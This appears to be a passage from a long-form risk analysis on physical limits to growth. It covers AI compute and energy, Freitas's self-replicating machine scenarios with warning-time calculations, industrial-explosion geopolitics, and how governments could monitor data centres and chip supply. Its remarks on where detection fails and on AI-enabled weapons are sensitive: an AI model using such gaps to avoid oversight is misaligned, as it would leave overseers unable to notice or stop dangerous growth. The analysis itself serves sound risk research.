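Electrical power strongly limits how quickly AI companies could expand their hardware. If computing capacity grew 2.5 times a year, a thousandfold increase would take about seven and a half years. If chips continued to become 40% more efficient each year, AI data centres would then use about 1.4 TW, or 40% of the world's present electricity supply. A thousandfold expansion within one year would leave little time for chips to improve, so it would require at least 12 TW. That is more than half of all the energy people use, and a construction industry like today's could not build enough capacity to supply it.

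A thousandfold improvement in software would not require new power stations. Existing data centres could also run many AI researchers. At about 50 watt-hours per request for an AI agent, 1% of the energy that AI data centres used in 2025 would cover roughly 34 million requests a day, even if only 40% of the power reached the processors. AI companies would run short of computing power for experiments long before they ran short of energy to run AI workers.

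In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and further progress depends on better chips and new factories. In another, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to design chips and build factories much faster. Current construction times would then be a poor guide to how long the hardware would take.

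## Whether a speed limit leaves time to respond

A limit on growth is most reassuring if it gives people time to stop a catastrophe. Freitas argued that it does for ecophagy, because vigilant monitoring would give early warning of every scenario he examined. But slow growth only helps if people notice it before it does serious harm and have some way to stop it. By his own figures, people would often have only hours to act, and harmful uses of AI might cause no visible physical growth.

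### Calculating the warning time

The argument that a speed limit makes people safe has four premises:

1. Growth cannot exceed a certain rate.
2. Serious harm requires growth to a certain size.
3. People will notice the growth well before it reaches that size.
4. They can stop it in the time that remains.

Physics can establish the limit on the rate. The other premises depend on what the growing thing does, what instruments people have, and what defences they have already built.

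The warning time W is the number of doublings between detection and serious harm, multiplied by the doubling time T:

W = T log₂(H/D).

D is the size at which people notice the growth, and H is the size at which it does serious harm. If H is a thousand times D, about ten doublings remain after people notice. That gives them about ten years if the size doubles every year, but less than three hours if it doubles every 1,000 seconds. Making detectors a thousand times more sensitive adds only about ten doublings, while halving the growth rate doubles the warning time. If H is smaller than D, the harm comes before anyone notices.

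### Replicators on the sea floor

Freitas's "gray plankton" scenario has replicators growing on the sea floor, using carbon from methane deposits and dissolved carbon dioxide, before they move onto land to consume the biosphere. He expected their heat to give them away. Instruments could easily detect a temperature change of 1 °C across the bottom 100 metres of water. If the water is still, heat passes through it only by conduction, and the flow needed to maintain that difference is

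0.5 × 1/100 = 0.005 watts per square metre,

where 0.5 is the thermal conductivity of seawater. Over the whole sea floor this comes to about 2 × 10¹² watts. Replicators that copy themselves every 1,000 seconds and release 100 MJ/kg would produce that much heat when they weighed 2 × 10⁷ kg in total.

This is less than a billionth of the carbon available in the sea, but replicators detected at this stage would need only 28 more doublings to weigh as much as the biosphere. At 1,000 seconds each, those doublings would take less than eight hours if nothing slowed them.

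The threshold is also much too low. Heat from the Earth's interior flows through the surface at about 0.05 watts per square metre, ten times the threshold. By the same formula, that flow would create a difference of 10 °C across the bottom 100 metres, but Freitas reports typical differences of only about 0.6 °C per 100 metres in water 300 to 1,000 metres deep. The formula fails because turbulence in the deep sea typically carries heat 100 to 1,000 times faster than conduction does. Maintaining a difference of 1 °C would therefore take 0.5 to 5 watts per square metre.

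Water also takes time to warm. Warming it by 1 °C at the sea floor, tapering to zero 100 metres above, takes about 2 × 10⁸ joules per square metre. A heat flow of 0.005 watts per square metre would take 1,300 years to supply that energy. Fast replicators would have released enough heat for this warming only once their total mass reached about 8 × 10¹⁴ kg.

The table shows how much warning each detection threshold would give. The last column is for a swarm of 1.3 × 10¹² kg, which might be enough to kill most living things, according to the rough calculation in the section on waste heat.

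| What people detect | Mass of replicators | Time until they outweigh the biosphere | Time until they could kill most life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single replicator | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ kg | 28 hours | 25 hours |
| Freitas's threshold | 2 × 10⁷ kg | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Heat equal to the natural flow | 2 × 10⁸ kg | 7 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 1 °C difference, with ocean mixing | 2 × 10⁹ to 2 × 10¹⁰ kg | 5–6 hours | 2–3 hours |
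| 1 °C difference, including the time to warm the water | 8 × 10¹⁴ kg | 45 minutes | Already past |

More sensitive thermometers near the sea floor would detect the heat sooner. Freitas also suggested looking for the replicators themselves, which is a better idea. At his threshold there would be about 20 million on each square metre of sea floor, roughly the number of natural cells of similar size in the bottom millimetre of water. But as the first row shows, even someone who noticed the first replicator would have little more than a day to respond.

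Other obstacles might give people more time. Combining methane with carbon dioxide yields only 0.5 MJ per kilogram of carbon, 1/200 of the energy Freitas assumes the replicators use. To get the rest by burning methane, they would have to bring oxygen down from the surface in tiny tanks, which would probably take much longer than 1,000 seconds. They would then have to reach land and, traveling at wind speed, would take about three days to get to places 2,500 km from the sea.

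### Twenty months or four hours

Freitas's 20-month estimate for machines on land has the same problem. He thought people would detect the 4 °C of warming and have "plenty of advance warning to mount an effective defense". But at the power that causes this warming, the machines could build 10⁸ kg of new machines per second, which is fast enough to build the 1.3 × 10¹² kg swarm in less than four hours. If killing most life took a hundred times as many machines, building them would take 15 days.

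Freitas considered attackers who build a large population of machines first and start killing later. He recommended fighting them during the building phase, when defenders have more advantages. Destroying a machine usually takes fewer resources than building one, and defenders can concentrate on fighting while the attackers also have to replicate. He thought that once the killing starts, the only advantage that remains fully effective is a large defence prepared beforehand.

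### Detection without a defence

The time available to respond to grey dust, airborne replicators that would block out sunlight, depends heavily on preparation. Freitas calculated that about 3.5 hours would pass between the first detectable dimming of the Sun, at 1%, and complete darkness. His formulas imply longer replication times, which would make the gap between 5 and 19 hours. Better dust monitors might detect the replicators at a hundred-millionth of their final mass, which would extend the warning to between 19 hours and three days.

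His proposed defence is a fleet of machines that spread a fine net over the whole Earth and let it sink through the atmosphere. One sweep takes about 24 hours, so the dust might block the Sun before the sweep finishes. That might not be fatal, because plants can survive a few days without light and the dust stops growing exponentially once it blocks the Sun. But the defenders would need to have about 88,000 tonnes of machines ready in advance, with 88 kg at each of a million sites (roughly one site per town).

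Slower replication would make this defence much easier. If the replicators take 14,700 seconds to copy themselves, those left after one daily sweep could multiply about 350-fold before the next, so the net could miss one in 350 and still hold the population steady. If they take 3,700 seconds, it could miss only about one in 14 billion.

According to a general formula from Freitas, a fixed force of defensive machines can hold a population of replicators steady if the defenders' mass is at least t/τ times the replicators' mass, where t is the time a defender takes to find and disable one replicator and τ is the replication time. If t is 10 seconds and τ is 1,000 seconds, the defenders need only 1% of the replicators' mass. But the required force doubles each time the replicator population doubles. A day's delay would multiply the required force by about 10²⁶ if the replicators double every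 1,000 seconds, but by only 1.002 if they double once a year.

McCluskey objected that early detection often isn't enough, and gave AIDS, wildfires and military invasions as examples. He saw no obvious reason to expect the technology for containing replicators to improve faster than the technology for attacking with them. Mirror bacteria could be a slower example. If they doubled every ten days and scientists found them when the sea contained a tonne of them, they would take another nine months to reach 100 million tonnes. That time might not help, because nobody knows how to remove a bacterium from the whole ocean. The bacteria could also infect people and animals long before then.

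Freitas's proposals include infrared satellites to look for hot spots, and research into defences. He also estimated that inspecting every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year would take 10²¹ microscopic machines using 10 gigawatts in total. That is a tiny share of world energy use, but the machines are far beyond existing technology. His proposed moratorium on building artificial replicators that can forage for themselves depends least on warning time, because it would take effect before any growth began.

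### Two doublings ahead

An industrial explosion would grow much more slowly than these replicators, but it might do harm after far fewer doublings. With yearly doubling, a two-year lead gives a fourfold advantage, which could be enough to do harm and would arise far below any physical limit.

The table shows how quickly one country could pull ahead of a rival whose output stayed the same. The last column gives the leading country's growth over 168 days, the time Tesla took to build its Shanghai factory, to show how far the rival might fall behind while building a single plant.

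| Doubling time | From equal output to four times the rival's | Growth during one factory's construction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1 year | 1.9 times |
| 16 days | 1 month | 1,400 times |

International agreements take longer to bring into force than factories take to build. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force four years after countries first signed it, and an economy that doubled every year would grow 16-fold in that time.

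Converting a country's resources into military power depends on its workforce, industry and political will, as AEI's *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* explains, so four times the output doesn't necessarily bring four times the military power. Automation would weaken some of these constraints. Binder argues that an automated economy could build weapons without defence workers and would need ever fewer soldiers to use them, so a country with a small population could defeat a much larger one.

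In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The figure presumably comes from the roughly 30 years that economies have recently taken to double. But total output is a poor measure of technology. The US economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, which is three doublings, yet American technology is not 90 years ahead. The comparison works better if output doubles because of new inventions than if a country builds twice as many of the same factories.

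War could also start before anyone had a decisive lead. The Hoover Institution, an American research institute, warns that China might see war as a rational gamble if it thought it could outproduce the United States in a long conflict. It adds that Japan misjudged how quickly American industry could mobilise in 1941. A country that expected to fall far behind might also attack while it still had a chance of winning. So the size at which growth becomes dangerous depends partly on what governments expect.

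Within a country, the danger is political. Binder points out that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which helps keep rulers accountable. Rulers who could fund themselves from automated factories, as some now do from oil, could more easily ignore their people.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers whether a leading country could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. If every economy grew at the same constant rate, their shares would never change. But Davidson expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do all the work, because a larger economy can then build more workers. He illustrates this with the formula

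Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's initial output and k is a constant. The growth rate then rises in proportion to output, so larger economies grow faster.

Suppose two separate trading blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output. By this formula, when the larger bloc has grown 18-fold, the smaller has grown only 2.7-fold, and the larger produces 91% of the total. World output is then about 12 times its starting level. If energy use grew in proportion, it would be around 240 TW, less than half the amount at which waste heat adds 1 watt per square metre.

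Davidson discusses several reasons this might not happen. A country with less than half of world output would lose the race if all the others traded with each other. However, the United States and its allies already produce more than half, and Davidson thinks either the United States or China could reach that share alone by leading in AI. Cutting off trade would also lower a country's output, because no country can make everything it needs, but faster growth would shorten the recovery. If output fell by two-thirds, it would take 19 months to recover if it doubled every year, but only 11 days if it doubled every week.

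Davidson takes most seriously the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by helping foreign manufacturers than by working only at home. Preventing them from doing so would take a large, coordinated effort. Davidson thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that restricts authoritarian countries' access to advanced AI, but he is unsure whether it would succeed. He leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

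A ceiling could let the countries behind catch up, because the leader would stop growing once it ran out of sunlight or safe room for waste heat. With yearly doubling, a two-year lead would disappear two years after the leader reached the ceiling. But Davidson notes that the leader might avoid the ceiling by claiming energy and materials in space, which could make its lead permanent.

Growth rates matter even more for a single company. In one of Davidson's examples, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before competitors catch up. To own more than the rest of the world's $400 trillion by then, it would have to double its capital every month. If its capital doubled only once a year, overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years, and the monopoly would probably have ended long before that. A reliable rate limit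 would therefore offer some protection in this case.

### AI that needs no new hardware

An AI system could become dangerous without physical growth visible to outsiders, because better software can make existing chips more capable. Satellite images and electricity readings also can't show whether a data centre is being used to answer ordinary questions or to design a biological weapon.

The energy involved could be small. Suppose each request to an AI agent uses 50 watt-hours in the processors and does as much work as a skilled person does in a day. A 100-megawatt data centre could then do about 4,000 person-years of work in little more than an hour. Turning the results into a weapon would still require laboratories and materials, but perhaps not many, because microbes can supply most of the growth themselves.

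*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. The dangers it discusses include new weapons of mass destruction and dictatorships that rely on AI. Institutions would have to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, with little time for debate or trial and error. Superintelligent AI that shared human goals might help, but some of the dangers could arrive before it did. The paper therefore recommends preparing now, for example with policies on data centres and the chip supply chain that would make it harder for a few people to seize power.

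Outsiders need access to AI companies to notice rapid progress in software. METR used internal data, not monitoring of power stations, to find that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. Even good access might give little warning, because a company may not discover a dangerous ability until it tests a finished model.

### What satellites and inspectors could see

Physical growth is much easier to monitor. Even with Binder's very light solar panels, which average 40 watts per square metre, a secret industry using 1 gigawatt would need 25 square kilometres of them. Suppose other countries noticed the industry at that size, and it became a serious threat at 100 gigawatts, roughly the energy use of the Netherlands. To grow from one to the other, it would have to double six or seven times. At one doubling a year, other countries would have more than six years to respond. At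 one doubling every 16 days, they would have three and a half months, which is enough for sanctions or a military strike but probably not for a new treaty.

An industrial explosion should be slower at the start than in its later stages. Denain and Rivière point out that robot output can't rise far above its present trend until new factories open. Production across all types of robot now doubles about every three years on average. Orders for factory equipment would therefore give some warning before the robots appeared.

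Total electricity use would be a worse signal, because at first it would grow much more slowly than machinery output. Existing economic statistics would reveal the growth even later, since the latest detailed input-output tables for the United States describe 2017. A government that wanted early warning would need up-to-date figures on machine tools, robots and precision gears.

Chemical limits could also make some replicators easier to monitor. Freitas expects that if machines can build diamond parts reliably only at very low temperatures, they would have to do it inside refrigerated factories. Inspectors could look for those factories instead of searching the soil and sea for microscopic machines.

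For AI, the most visible targets are large data centres and the factories that make their chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so governments have an obvious place to control the supply. In an episode of the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, Thomas Larson and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discuss a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction", with some American data centres built in Mongolia. Apparently, each side could destroy the other's data centres if the other broke the agreement. That would be much harder if advanced AI ran on a few easily hidden computers.

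An agreement of this kind could slow AI progress by limiting the supply of new chips, but existing chips would keep running. Inspectors would have to know where those were and what they were used for. The longer governments waited, the more chips they would have to track, and the less computing power a secret project would need as software improved.
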